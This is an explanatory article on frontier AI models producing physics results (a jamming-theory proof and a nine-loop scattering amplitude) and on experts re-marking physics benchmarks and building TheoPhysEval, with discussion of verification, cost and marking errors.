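The theory contains a function p, which is positive because it comes from a probability, and p satisfies a differential equation that involves a. A standard technique is to multiply such an equation by a second function and integrate. The technique works with almost any second function, but most choices lead nowhere. The proof uses f(1 − f), where f is another function in the theory, which falls from 1 to 0. Nearly everything then cancels, leaving

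c (D − 2N) = (1 − a − b) K

where c is a third exponent and D, N and K are integrals. The 2014 theory already included the condition D = 2N, which expresses the fact that the system is at the edge of stability. The left side is therefore zero. K is positive, because p is positive and f lies between 0 and 1, so 1 − a − b must be zero.

The numerical solution made it clear that f stays between 0 and 1, but did not prove it. Parisi and Zamponi's paper proves it using a type of equation that biologists use to model the spread of an advantageous gene through a population.

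Zamponi told Live Science for *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI* that when he read the first version, he saw at once that the main idea was right. That version also contained errors. He and Parisi pointed out inconsistencies, which Claude corrected. They also checked the proof carefully, cut obscure and unnecessary passages, and published the full conversation. A physics journal published the paper in July 2026. The proof assumes the equations of the 2014 theory and the existence of their solution, which mathematicians have not established rigorously. Its central step is about a page long, so a specialist can check it in full.

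### How much credit the models deserve

One objection is that people had already done the creative part. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) makes this point about the gluon paper. The physicists chose the problem and the half-collinear regime, and the underlying observation comes from earlier work by Edward Witten and others. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but Krys also concludes that the first insight was human. He tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could find the flaw in the textbook argument without web search. It failed when he asked whether the argument had exceptions, and again when he told it that a flaw existed. It succeeded once he added that the flaw appeared for special momenta and asked in which kind of spacetime this happened. In the jamming project, the physicists also supplied the conjecture, the equations and the stability condition.

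The objection is right about who framed the problems, but that doesn't mean the remaining steps were easy. Specialists had worked on both problems without finding those steps. Strominger says his group might have found a trick the next day, or never. Krys puts his chance of producing the gluon proof without strong help below 5%.

Some sceptics also describe the models' work as mere pattern-finding, which fits the gluon conjecture fairly well. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study, whom OpenAI quotes in its announcement, has long suspected that computers could automate the search for simple formulas, and he finds this example especially well suited to AI. The description fits the proofs less well, because a pattern that holds in six cases may not hold in a seventh. Zamponi concedes that a pure mathematician who worked on such equations full time might have spotted the jamming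 proof. He thinks the main thing Claude gave him was access to that kind of training, which lies just outside his own field.

The bias towards publicising successes is harder to answer. Neither case gives a success rate, although failed attempts cannot make a correct proof wrong and anyone can read the jamming conversation. The known failures, in spring 2025 and in Lupsasca's first session, were reported because a success followed. Bubeck and colleagues also warn that results can depend on fine details of the prompts and be hard to reproduce.

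Zamponi's next project is a useful comparison because he described it before knowing its outcome. He is using AI to study a model in which spheres land one at a time in random positions and never move again. He told Live Science that AI has greatly sped up writing code, but that he has had to supply the vast majority of the ideas himself.

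## A sceptic's public challenge: the nine-loop amplitude

Matt von Hippel also named his problems before anyone knew whether AI could solve them, but he did so as a sceptic. He is a science writer who used to calculate scattering amplitudes for a living. In *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*, posted on his blog 4 gravitons on 7 August 2026, he listed results that would make him start to worry about AI. By the end of the month, two physicists at Anthropic had contacted him to say that Claude had obtained one of these results, the six-particle amplitude at nine loops in a theory called planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills.

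### The terms of the challenge

Von Hippel considered the AI results in his old field so far student-level and asked for progress on its big open problems instead. Besides the nine-loop amplitude, he mentioned the question of whether N=8 supergravity, a highly symmetric theory of gravity, gives infinite answers at seven loops. He would also have accepted a calculation one loop beyond the state of the art for gravitational waves or particle colliders. In each case the AI could use only as much computing power as an academic can get.

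The limit on computing power was central to the test. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest post on Anthropic's website, von Hippel (2026) wrote that researchers could in principle solve any of these problems with known methods if they had far more computers. He wanted to know whether an AI could get round such a limit, because critics of the most alarming predictions about AI often reply that the feats involved would take too much computing power. An AI that designed self-replicating nanobots, for example, would have to model molecules on an enormous scale. A computational problem also seemed to him a more solid test, because nobody knows how hard a new idea is to find until somebody finds it.

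Von Hippel took the nine-loop target from Anastasia Volovich, whom he credits in 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field*. She said in a talk in June that people should measure any "AI takeover" against the nine-loop calculation. She was speaking at a conference in honour of Lance Dixon, a professor at Stanford University and the SLAC laboratory who has led much of the work on this amplitude. Von Hippel knew the problem well, having co-authored the five-loop result in 2016 and the six- and seven-loop results in 2019.

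### Why each loop costs so much more

The gluon formula that GPT-5.2 Pro found was a tree-level result. Corrections to such a result come from diagrams with closed loops. Conservation of momentum fixes the momentum of every line in a tree diagram, but not the momentum circulating around a loop, so physicists have to add up (integrate) the contributions from every possible value. Each loop momentum has four components, so a nine-loop diagram requires 36 integrations. The number of diagrams also rises steeply with each loop. Von Hippel says the work typically grows exponentially with the number of loops, or even factorially, which is faster.

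Most calculations therefore stop at two or three loops. Even the most precise predictions in particle physics go only to five loops, according to *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

Physicists can go further in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. "N=4" means that it has four supersymmetries, which relate particles of different spin, and "planar" means that physicists keep only the diagrams they can draw on a flat page without crossing lines. The theory doesn't describe real particles, but it is good for testing methods. Symmetry determines its four- and five-particle amplitudes. *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (Dixon and Li, 2026) therefore calls six-gluon scattering with exactly two minus-helicity gluons the simplest nontrivial case.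 The science reporter 张 (2026) recounts in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* that Dixon's team went from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023.

### The bootstrap method

The team reached eight loops using a method called a bootstrap. *The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026) explains that the integrals involved are often too difficult to evaluate directly, but that physicists who know enough about the properties of the answer can sometimes work it out from those alone. They write down the most general function the answer could be, with an unknown coefficient in front of each term, and then impose physical conditions until only one function is left.

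A toy example shows how this works. Suppose an amplitude depends on two quantities, u and v, and physicists know that it contains only products of two logarithms, plus a constant. With X for the logarithm of u and Y for the logarithm of v, the most general candidate is

F = aX² + bXY + cY² + d

The four coefficients are unknown. Now suppose that u and v belong to identical particles, so that swapping them must leave F unchanged. Then a = c. Suppose also that F has to be zero whenever u equals v. Setting Y = X gives (a + b + c)X² + d, which is zero for every X only if d = 0 and b = −2a. What remains is

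F = a(X − Y)²

Only the constant a is still unknown. If an earlier calculation of the amplitude in the special case v = 1, where Y = 0, gave ½X², then a = ½ and F = ½(X − Y)², with no need to evaluate the general integral.

The real conditions are of the same kind. They include symmetry under swapping identical particles, symmetry under mirror reflection, and agreement with separate calculations for special values of the momenta. But the candidate functions are much more complicated. A logarithm comes from one integration, while these functions come from a series of integrations, two for each loop, which makes 18 at nine loops. The number of possible terms is enormous, so the conditions become a huge system of linear equations for the coefficients.

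Some of the inputs are educated guesses, including the types of function in the starting list. Researchers can usually detect a bad guess, because a wrong list of functions could not satisfy so many conditions by luck. In the toy example, if the known result at v = 1 had been the cube of X, no choice of the four coefficients would have reproduced it.

### How Claude did the calculation

The Anthropic physicists used the model Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Science, a harness for researchers. According to 新智元, their prompt simply stated the problem, which was to compute the six-particle amplitude in this theory at nine loops. They then told Claude that they were going to bed and that it should keep working until they told it to stop, reporting its progress every four to six hours. Claude ran for several days.

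Claude obtained the amplitude by two routes. One was a direct bootstrap of the six-particle amplitude, for which it wrote its own code in Python with SymPy, a free algebra library. The other started from a form factor, a simpler object that describes how a single source produces three particles. Dixon and his collaborators had used this second route to reach eight loops. The route relies on antipodal duality, a relation they had noticed between finished results. Reversing the order of the integrations in the form factor and changing the variables gives the six-particle amplitude for a restricted set of momenta.

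On the form-factor route, the older procedure gave a nine-loop system with 1.85 million unknowns, which did not fit in the computer's memory. Claude used antipodal duality to guess part of the answer in advance and, with the help of symmetries, reduced the unknowns to 76,000. A full table with one equation per unknown would shrink from about 3.4 trillion entries to about 5.8 billion.

Claude solved the equations with whole numbers, which avoided rounding errors, and could check the result by repeating the calculation with different large prime numbers. The conditions then eliminated every candidate but one. Translated back into the amplitude, the answer has more than 30 billion terms for the restricted set of momenta alone, about 18 times the 1.67 billion at eight loops.

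张 reports that the two routes agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients compared. The same model carried out both routes and learned both from the same group's papers, so they were not fully independent and could rest on the same wrong assumption. But a slip in the code or algebra of one route would be very unlikely to produce the same numbers as the other.

Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000 at the prices an ordinary user pays, mostly for running Claude. The Python calculations in the direct bootstrap cost about $100, the price of renting 96 processors for a week. The run therefore easily met von Hippel's condition on computing power.

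### Dixon's verification

Dixon received the result on 1 September and spent two weeks checking it before confirming it was correct. He compared this kind of calculation to building a house of cards or baking a soufflé, because one coding mistake or wrong sign ruins it.

Such an answer is still much easier to check than to find. In the toy example, a reader can confirm in a few seconds that ½(X − Y)² satisfies all three conditions. Dixon was also unusually well prepared. His group had been training small AI models to predict amplitudes at higher loops because it had tools to verify any candidate a machine proposed, and Claude delivered its answer in the format the group uses. The check also tested the group's earlier results and methods, since the nine-loop calculation builds on them and an error there would probably have shown up. Dixon said he was verifying Claude's result while Claude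 was verifying all of his team's past work.

In an addendum to von Hippel's post, Dixon wrote that he was not heartbroken, partly because Claude had used methods he and his collaborators had developed. He thought Claude might understand his 2019 and 2023 papers better than anyone except him and his co-authors. He called it a great victory that a language model could carry out their complicated recipe and organise the computation. He distinguished this from finding new physical principles before people do, which he did not claim a model had done.

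It is harder to say how long people would have needed. 新智元 describes Dixon's team as having struggled with nine loops without success since 2023. But Kyle Cranmer, a member of the group, wrote on X that he wished they had had the time and resources for it, which suggests that they had not made an all-out attempt. They were also working on other things, including an eight-loop calculation of a different form factor that Dixon and Li presented at a conference in April 2026. The three years between the eight- and nine-loop results are therefore a poor measure of how much work Claude saved.

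### The group that used less AI

On 17 September, eight days before Anthropic announced its result, Song He, Jirong Jing and Xiang Li posted the core data for the six-particle amplitude from two to nine loops on Zenodo, a public archive for research files. Song He leads a group at the Institute of Theoretical Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The three physicists also used AI, but it had a smaller role. According to Dixon, GPT-6 calculated some of the constraints, and the physicists built the overall framework themselves.

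Von Hippel describes this as most of the result with much less AI assistance. Specialists got most of the way to nine loops at about the same time without handing the whole project to an AI, so the problem did not need an autonomous agent. Claude's contribution was to do the whole calculation with hardly any of the specialists' time, apart from the two weeks Dixon spent checking. Dixon joked that he had been scooped first by a machine, and then by humans and a machine together.

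### Did it pass the test?

Claude did what von Hippel had asked. He had published the target beforehand, so Anthropic could not pick an impressive result from many and present it as the test. Claude could not have memorised the answer either, because nobody had published it.

Anthropic still had some room for selection, because von Hippel had named several targets and the company chose which to attempt. Outsiders don't know whether the company also tried the supergravity problem, or how many attempts at the nine-loop amplitude failed.

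Von Hippel writes in 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026) that the problem had a clear recipe, which researchers had refined and explained over several papers. The recipe is not easy, and he expects many people to be surprised that an affordable program can follow it with so little guidance. He was not very surprised himself, because he had been watching what people did with these tools. He doubts this would have been possible six months earlier.

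Having a recipe also helps explain why Claude could work alone here when Schwartz had to supervise it closely. Schwartz's project extended a published method too, but a wrong jet function still gave a plausible curve, and it took an expert to notice the error. In a bootstrap, most mistakes leave the equations with no solution, so the agent can tell something is wrong without asking anyone. Fable 5.1 is also newer than the model Schwartz used, and we can't tell from these two cases how much of the difference came from the model rather than the problem.

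The result is less informative about the question behind the challenge, whether AI can get round a shortage of computing power. Von Hippel had expected the known method to need so much computing power that someone would have to invent a new technique. But published techniques were enough, and the calculation cost about as much as a textbook. Claude saved a meaningful amount of computation by reducing the number of unknowns, but it used a duality that physicists already knew. The calculation needed less computing power than von Hippel had thought, as the progress of Song He's group also suggests, so Claude did not have to overcome the shortage he had in mind.

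He now thinks the result is weak evidence about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs, but strong evidence about what a theoretical physicist with $1,000 to spare can do. He contrasts that sum with the $15 million he says OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result cost. His $1,000 is the low end for a single route, and it excludes the time of the Anthropic physicists and Dixon. He also finds it odd that the language model accounted for at least 90% of the computing cost, which means the job took about ten times as much computing as it would have if a person had written the code. Still, the cost was lower than the annual travel budgets in research grants he has applied for.

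### Payment and missing logs

Anthropic paid von Hippel to write the guest post. He says he asked for payment because he is a freelancer with no salary, and charged roughly the middle of his usual range for journalism. Anthropic could suggest only light edits. It asked him to clarify a few points and add scientific detail, and he says he did not change his message. He signed nothing, not even a non-disclosure agreement, so that he could say publicly if the company tried to influence him.

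He has not seen the logs of the run, but he gives several reasons for believing Anthropic's account. Its physicists looked up details on the spot when he asked, and they did not seem to be pushing a polished message. Their description also matched what he expected Claude Science to be able to do. They had not used a model reserved for internal use, so other scientists can try similar problems and would soon discover any exaggeration. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only on 1 September, after its physicists had contacted him, so the run presumably began before the public had access. That doesn't weaken his argument, since anyone can use the model now.

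The payment and the missing logs don't much affect whether the amplitude is right, because Dixon checked it and the files are on Zenodo for other specialists to examine. Both matter more for the claim that Claude worked from a single prompt with almost no help, which rests on the company's word. Another group could test that claim by giving Fable 5.1 the same prompt without access to the published answer.

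Anthropic contacted Dixon only after it had the result, which surprised von Hippel. AI companies had mostly spoken to an academic before attempting a problem in that person's field, and he had assumed they would again. He has asked Anthropic to approach the scientists involved first if it tries any of his other targets. He says this is polite, and also a way to make sure the company has understood the problem and has a plan for checking the answer. The nine-loop amplitude was particularly easy to verify, and the next problem might not be.

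He tells other scientists that AI can probably solve a problem if they can't solve it themselves but think someone with better programming skills or expertise in another field could. He does not put quantum gravity in that category. In his view, physicists working on it disagree about which unwelcome consequences of a theory to accept, and more technical skill would not settle this disagreement.

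## Experts re-mark six physics benchmarks

Schwartz, Parisi and Dixon all saw models produce correct research results, but models of the same generation scored poorly on the standard tests. On CritPt, a set of problems modelled on small research projects, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the best score in May 2026, at 30.6%, according to Hugging Face's *physics-intern*. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 32.3%.

John Sous of Yale University, who works with such models, writes in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that they still drift during a research project, make inconsistent choices and forget what they have already established. Low scores therefore seemed plausible, but physicists were reporting that the models helped them a lot with calculations. So Sous, Ali Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale, asked specialists to go through six physics benchmarks and find out why the models were losing marks.

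### The six benchmarks

More than 50 physicists at over 30 institutions, led by Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Illinois, wrote CritPt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as 71 unpublished challenges from about a dozen subfields, divided into roughly 190 smaller tasks. Each challenge ends in a number, a formula or a function that a program can check. The authors keep the solutions private and mark answers on their own server, which returns only a total score. This protects against contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing which answers the server rejected and why.

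HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-vetted questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The physics part has 230 multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and the auditors used the 202 without images. CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions written by specialists in condensed matter theory, which deals with solids and other systems of many interacting particles.

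The other three draw on public exercises and examinations, so contamination is more likely. UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PHYBench goes up to Physics Olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics contains more advanced problems. The auditors used 100 questions from each.

### Marking errors and faulty questions

The reviewers sorted the cases into three groups. In a model error, the question and its reference solution were sound and the model's answer was wrong. In a marking error, the model was right but the marker rejected its answer. A faulty question had an incorrect reference solution, contradictory conditions or a missing assumption that the solver could not infer.

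One PHYBench question puts three identical balls on a smooth surface, touching one another, with a rope tied round them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball rests on top and pushes them apart. Given that each ball weighs P, the solver must find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference solution is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives

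P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = √6P/18

Both are about 0.136P, but PHYBench's marking program gave the model no credit. In a PRISM-Physics problem about a diver, the program rejected an answer that differed from the reference only in notation. For instance, the answer had bx/m where the reference had (b/m)x.

Some of the faulty questions could be spotted without specialist knowledge. One PRISM-Physics question, about how long an electron takes to reach a detector, offers three times to choose from but gives neither a distance nor a speed. GPT-5.6 Sol answered that the time could not be determined, and was marked wrong. In an HLE-Physics question about the apparent angles between stars, the quantity to find is one minus a cosine, divided by one minus another cosine. Neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, yet the reference answer is −√2. The algebra in the reference solution is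 right until a mistake in the last line. The model's answer, 2 − √2, is correct.

CritPt's ambiguities are subtler. Challenge 44 concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which spins on a hexagonal grid interact with their neighbours. Every interaction has strength 1, and the solver must find the number of lowest-energy states and their energy to three decimal places, but the problem doesn't give the formula for the energy. Physicists describe such spins either with Pauli matrices, whose possible values are +1 and −1, or with spin operators, which are half as large. Each term in the energy multiplies two spins together, so using spin operators gives a quarter of the energy that using Pauli matrices does. Both conventions are common, and a solver who picked the wrong one would fail after doing all the physics correctly. The reviewer added the formula, written with Pauli matrices, and left the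 task unchanged.

For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, reviewers repaired faulty questions in this way where they could. They simply removed them from the other four sets.

### The scores before and after

The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's average over four attempts, except that the first CritPt figure is an average over five.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
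| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Other models improved too, but not all to the same level, which suggests the corrected questions are not trivial. On CritPt, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 28.6% to 78.2%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no tools, rose from 17.7% to 54.6%.

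On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the gain comes from correcting marking errors. Both use programs that apply fixed rules to the form of an answer. After the correction, GPT-5.6 Sol got about 78 of the 87 remaining PHYBench questions right in an average attempt. Counting the 13 questions that reviewers removed as wrong, its score would still be 78%, three times the original. UGPhysics, which uses an AI judge when the rules fail, had only three marking errors and the smallest gain. Across these three benchmarks, reviewers examined 152 rejected answers and attributed four to mistakes by the model.

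On HLE-Physics, by contrast, the marker made only four errors. In an average attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol answered about 96 of the original 202 questions correctly, and about 91 of the 116 that remained after the review. Its score rose only because the reviewers removed 86 questions, so the rise depends on their having been right to call those questions faulty.

The selection also favoured the model. Reviewers checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every one of up to five earlier attempts, so they could remove only questions it had failed. Of the 116 left, it had already been marked correct on 104 at least once. Ansari and colleagues reply that they did not just remove the hard questions, because in many cases the model had solved a removed question correctly and the reference answer was wrong. That is a fair point, but nobody tested the model on repaired versions of the 86 removed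 questions, so 78.7% could be too high or too low an estimate for the original exam.

CMT-Benchmark allows a cleaner comparison, because the auditors kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 of them and used the same marking procedure before and after. The repairs still required judgement. One question was which of four statements about a quantum magnet are true. One of the statements was that the correlation between distant spins dies away in a magnetic field. Taken literally, this is false, because the field pulls all the spins the same way and leaves them correlated at any distance. The reference answer listed the statement as true, but the model's answer left it out. The reviewer reworded the statement to subtract the effect of the field, which made it true, and the model then included it. This kind of repair makes a question precise but also gives the solver a hint.

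### Why the CritPt score rose so much

Rewording the challenges explains little of the rise in scores on CritPt. Reviewers had the expertise and time to review 56 of the 70 scored challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 82.6% on those 56 in their original wording, and 87.5% after 19 were repaired and two were dropped.

Most of the gap must therefore come from other differences between the two tests. The 32.3% is from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. According to its *CritPt Benchmark*, the firm ran all 70 problems without an agent harness and sent the answers to the benchmark authors' server. The Yale group ran the model in Codex, with tools. The official solutions were not available, so the reviewers worked out their own, and the group used an AI judge to compare the model's answers with them.

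The choice of 56 problems can't explain the difference. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 14 of the others, its score would still have been about 66% over the full 70, twice the published figure. The remaining possible explanations are the tools, the marking and the reference solutions. Ansari and colleagues suspect the marking in particular, because they had seen markers fail on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. But they could not inspect any decisions by CritPt's server, and tools also affect scores on these problems. When CritPt came out in September 2025, access to coding tools raised the best average from 4% to about 10%.

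The reviewers' solutions are a weak point because only one specialist worked on each problem. Specialists could use AI if they checked the result independently, but if a specialist and GPT-5.6 Sol made the same mistake, the wrong answer would have counted as right. A separate test by Anthropic suggests that this did not happen often enough to change the overall result. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and its Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% on the corrected version, although the company was testing its own model and used a different judge.

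### How far to trust the reviewers

The most widely repeated result is that only 12 of 250 supposed failures were the model's fault. That figure covers four of the six benchmarks, leaving out CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, though The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) wrongly applies it to all six. Of the 308 supposed failures across all six, 19 (6%) were model errors, 95 were marking errors and 194 were faulty questions.

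The larger total is less meaningful, however. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, reviewers examined every question they took on, whatever the model had answered, so the 51 faulty questions they found may include some the model got right. They also lacked the original marking decisions for those two sets, so they could not count marking errors. The 12 in 250 is the better estimate of how often a rejected answer was really the model's mistake.

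Even so, this figure is probably somewhat low. If a question was faulty, reviewers recorded it as faulty even if the model had also made a mistake. The reviewers were PhD students who saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed on 56, which went to a third reviewer. In 34 of those, the students disagreed only about whether the question or the marking was to blame. In the other 22, one student blamed the model and the other did not. If the third reviewer had blamed the model in all 22, it would have been held responsible for at most 34 of the 250 failures, or 14%. The other 54 cases had only one reviewer.

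A more serious gap is that nobody examined the 252 questions the marker had accepted on these four benchmarks. Some of those questions may also be faulty, and a model can pick the expected option in a multiple-choice question for a bad reason. Reviewing only the failures can reveal where a test was too harsh, but it misses any cases where the test was too generous.

### A revised CritPt from its authors

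The benchmark teams do not seem to have published a direct reply. However, the CritPt team has released a revised version, CritPt v2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted in October. Models now get a tool for running code. Seven frontier models solved 30 of the 70 problems in all five attempts, so the firm ranks models only on the 40 harder ones. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on these and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%.

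Counting the 30 easier problems as solved would put GPT-6 Astra at about 84% over all 70. On the original version, still without a harness, the best result is 35.7%, by the newer Claude Fable 5.2. This gap is the best support for the audit, because the v2 scores come from the authors' own server, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and do not depend on the Yale reviewers' solutions. However, the questions and the code tool changed together, so their effects cannot be separated.

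The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have also refined Humanity's Last Exam, cutting it to 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, but that score covers all subjects, so it can't confirm the corrected physics score. Errors on this scale also occur outside physics. In June 2026, the maintainers of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

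### What the model still got wrong

On the corrected benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed at least three of its four attempts on 45 questions. On some of these, it did the physics but then answered a slightly different question. One question asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, which are numbers that correct for counting the same diagram more than once. All four attempts found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals, giving about 0.09 instead of 192.

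In others, it overlooked a case that the question allowed. For example, it accepted a claim that a certain material is always superconducting, but the question allowed a setting in which electrons can't move between sites, so no current can flow.

The model also used correct results where they do not apply. When a projectile explodes in mid-air, the centre of mass of the fragments stays on the original path while they are all in flight. The model applied this rule to the fragments' landing points, but fragments can land at different times, in which case those points do not show where the fragments were at any one moment. Claude's reuse of old jet functions in Schwartz's project was the same kind of error, but Schwartz had no reference solution to check it against.

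Ansari and colleagues also tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, with the kind of harness that had worked on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made much less progress than in mathematics and did not fully solve any problem. Sous told The News International that he expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. In his view, interesting physics begins earlier, when someone encounters something confusing and builds a model to explain it.

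## Fifty unpublished theory problems: TheoPhysEval

Even after an old benchmark is corrected, a model may have seen its questions in training. In spring 2026 Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, avoided this by giving a frontier model a problem that he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong, but Kagan-Kans reports that it did better than Raju expected. Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind then asked other physicists for unpublished problems and compiled them into a test called TheoPhysEval.

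In September, Raju told a colloquium that the leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. In the finished test, which came out in October, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of about $2.30 each. The team was still completing the set in September, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much the models improved in a month.

### How the experts chose the problems

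Chandra and colleagues asked contributors for problems from current research whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Few results meet all these conditions. Physicists usually publish their good results, and the organisers told contributors to publish anything important rather than submit it. Some contributors used a minor result from their notes, but more adapted a recent paper.

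The organisers call these "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning that known techniques are enough to extend an existing result. They estimate that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less without AI, and that experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. The paper reports no trial with human solvers, so nobody has measured these times.

The problems cover 11 areas, and a few need little background. In one, two players sit in different holes out of three, neither knowing where the other is. They take turns ordering an air strike on any hole, and can safely strike their own. The solver must find the best strategy for each player. Bluffing matters because if a player never bombs their own hole, a miss reveals where they are. The opponent can rule out the hole that was hit and their own, which leaves only one. All five agents in the study solved this problem.

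Others are small programming projects. In one set of four linked problems, the solver writes a program from scratch to calculate how electrons behave in single boron and magnesium atoms, then extends it to a crystal containing both elements.

The mix of fields partly reflects whom the organisers knew, and partly which fields produce definite answers. Quantum field theory supplied seven problems and particle physics two. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that over roughly six months of collecting, the team had to make the problems harder with each new generation of models. But Chandra and colleagues did not discard a problem just because an agent could solve it. They wanted a fair sample of difficult research calculations, and keeping only those the models failed would have biased it.

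### The Page-time problem

One problem, which most physicists would not understand, is (slightly simplified) to find the Page time, given two branes at equal angles of π/10 from the vertical in a black-string background in four-dimensional anti-de Sitter space.

A black hole slowly gives off radiation, and the entropy of that radiation measures how strongly it is entangled with what remains of the black hole. The entropy rises at first, but if no information is lost, it must stop rising at some point, which physicists call the Page time. In anti-de Sitter space, a curved spacetime that theorists use to study gravity, they can calculate the entropy from geometry because it is proportional to the area of the smallest surface that meets certain conditions.

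There are two candidate surfaces. The first runs from a defect at the edge of the space to a brane, a sheet where the space ends, and its area stays constant. The second runs from the defect through the black hole to a matching defect on the far side, and its area grows with time. The surface with the smaller area gives the entropy, so the Page time is when the growing area equals the constant one.

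A human solver would probably begin by finding a 2021 paper by Raju, Andreas Karch and others, which treats a similar arrangement in five dimensions, and then rewrite its equations for four. The area is a sum along a curve, and each small step is weighted by a power of 1/(u sin θ), where u and θ give the position. The power is 3 in five dimensions and 2 in four. If the black hole's horizon is at u = 1, the factor that vanishes there also changes, from 1 − u³ to 1 − u².

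The new equations have no exact solution, and they break down at the endpoints, where a computer would divide by zero. The solver has to work out an approximate series near those points and use a "shooting" method for the rest. In this method, the solver guesses an unknown starting value, follows the equation to the other end, checks how far the result is from the required value, and adjusts the guess. Once both areas are known, the time at which they are equal is easy to find.

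Raju needed about a day, although he was an author of the earlier paper. The team estimates that before modern agents, few experts knew both the physics and the numerical methods, and that these experts would have needed several days.

The agents received only the short problem statement, not these steps. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved it both with and without web search, and Astra's run with web search cost $1.78. With web search, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, used the earlier paper's formulas for five dimensions, although the problem has four. Without web search, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash calculated the lengths of shortest curves instead of areas, which means using a power of 1 instead of 2 in the formula above. That would have been right in three dimensions, where the surface is a curve.

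### Turning formulas into numbers

The Page time is a number, so a program can mark it. Many answers in theoretical physics are formulas, which a program can mark wrongly, as happened on PHYBench. An AI judge would also make errors. So Chandra and colleagues gave the agents values for the quantities involved and asked for the resulting number.

One contributor, for example, asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical light particles, turn into photons inside a solid. The team added a specific material, an interaction strength and an axion speed, and asked for the rate at masses of 25 and 15 electronvolts. At that speed, an axion's energy is almost exactly its mass. Only the heavier axion has enough energy to set off the material's characteristic oscillation, which takes 16.6 electronvolts. A solver with the wrong formula is unlikely to get both rates right.

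The team also gave values for quantities that do not affect the answer, so an agent could not tell from the list of inputs which quantities belong in the formula. Some of the values have no physical meaning. For example, one problem defines two symbols that can only be −1, 0 or 1, then asks for the answer when they are 3 and 2. This makes the result hard to guess but still tests whether the agent has the right equations.

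Some ambiguity remained after the conversion. After the final runs, the team found that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, and it accepted answers based on any convention the agents had chosen. A few answers are whole numbers, such as the number of independent terms in an expression, which an agent could get right by luck more easily than a number with several decimal places. The team scored only the final answers, though it says Astra often gets the intermediate physics right too.

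### The scores

Each agent ran on a small virtual computer with two processors and 4 GB of memory. It had eight hours per problem, or 20 hours for the linked set, and no limit on cost. Agents could search the web on the "realistic" track but not on the "isolated" track, where they could still write and run code. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 50, and the average cost at list prices when agents had web search.

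| Agent | With web search | Without web search | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

Astra also used far fewer tokens than DeepSeek, about 37 million for all 50 problems compared with more than a billion. DeepSeek was cheaper only because its price per token is so low.

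Each agent attempted each problem only once per track, so the scores are less precise than they look. For 49 successes out of 50, a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90% to 99.7% for the true success rate. The formula assumes the problems are a random sample of independent tasks, but they are not. With web search, GLM made a sign error early in the linked set and failed all four problems as a result. Without search, it solved all four. On the other 46 problems, it solved 21 with search and 22 without.

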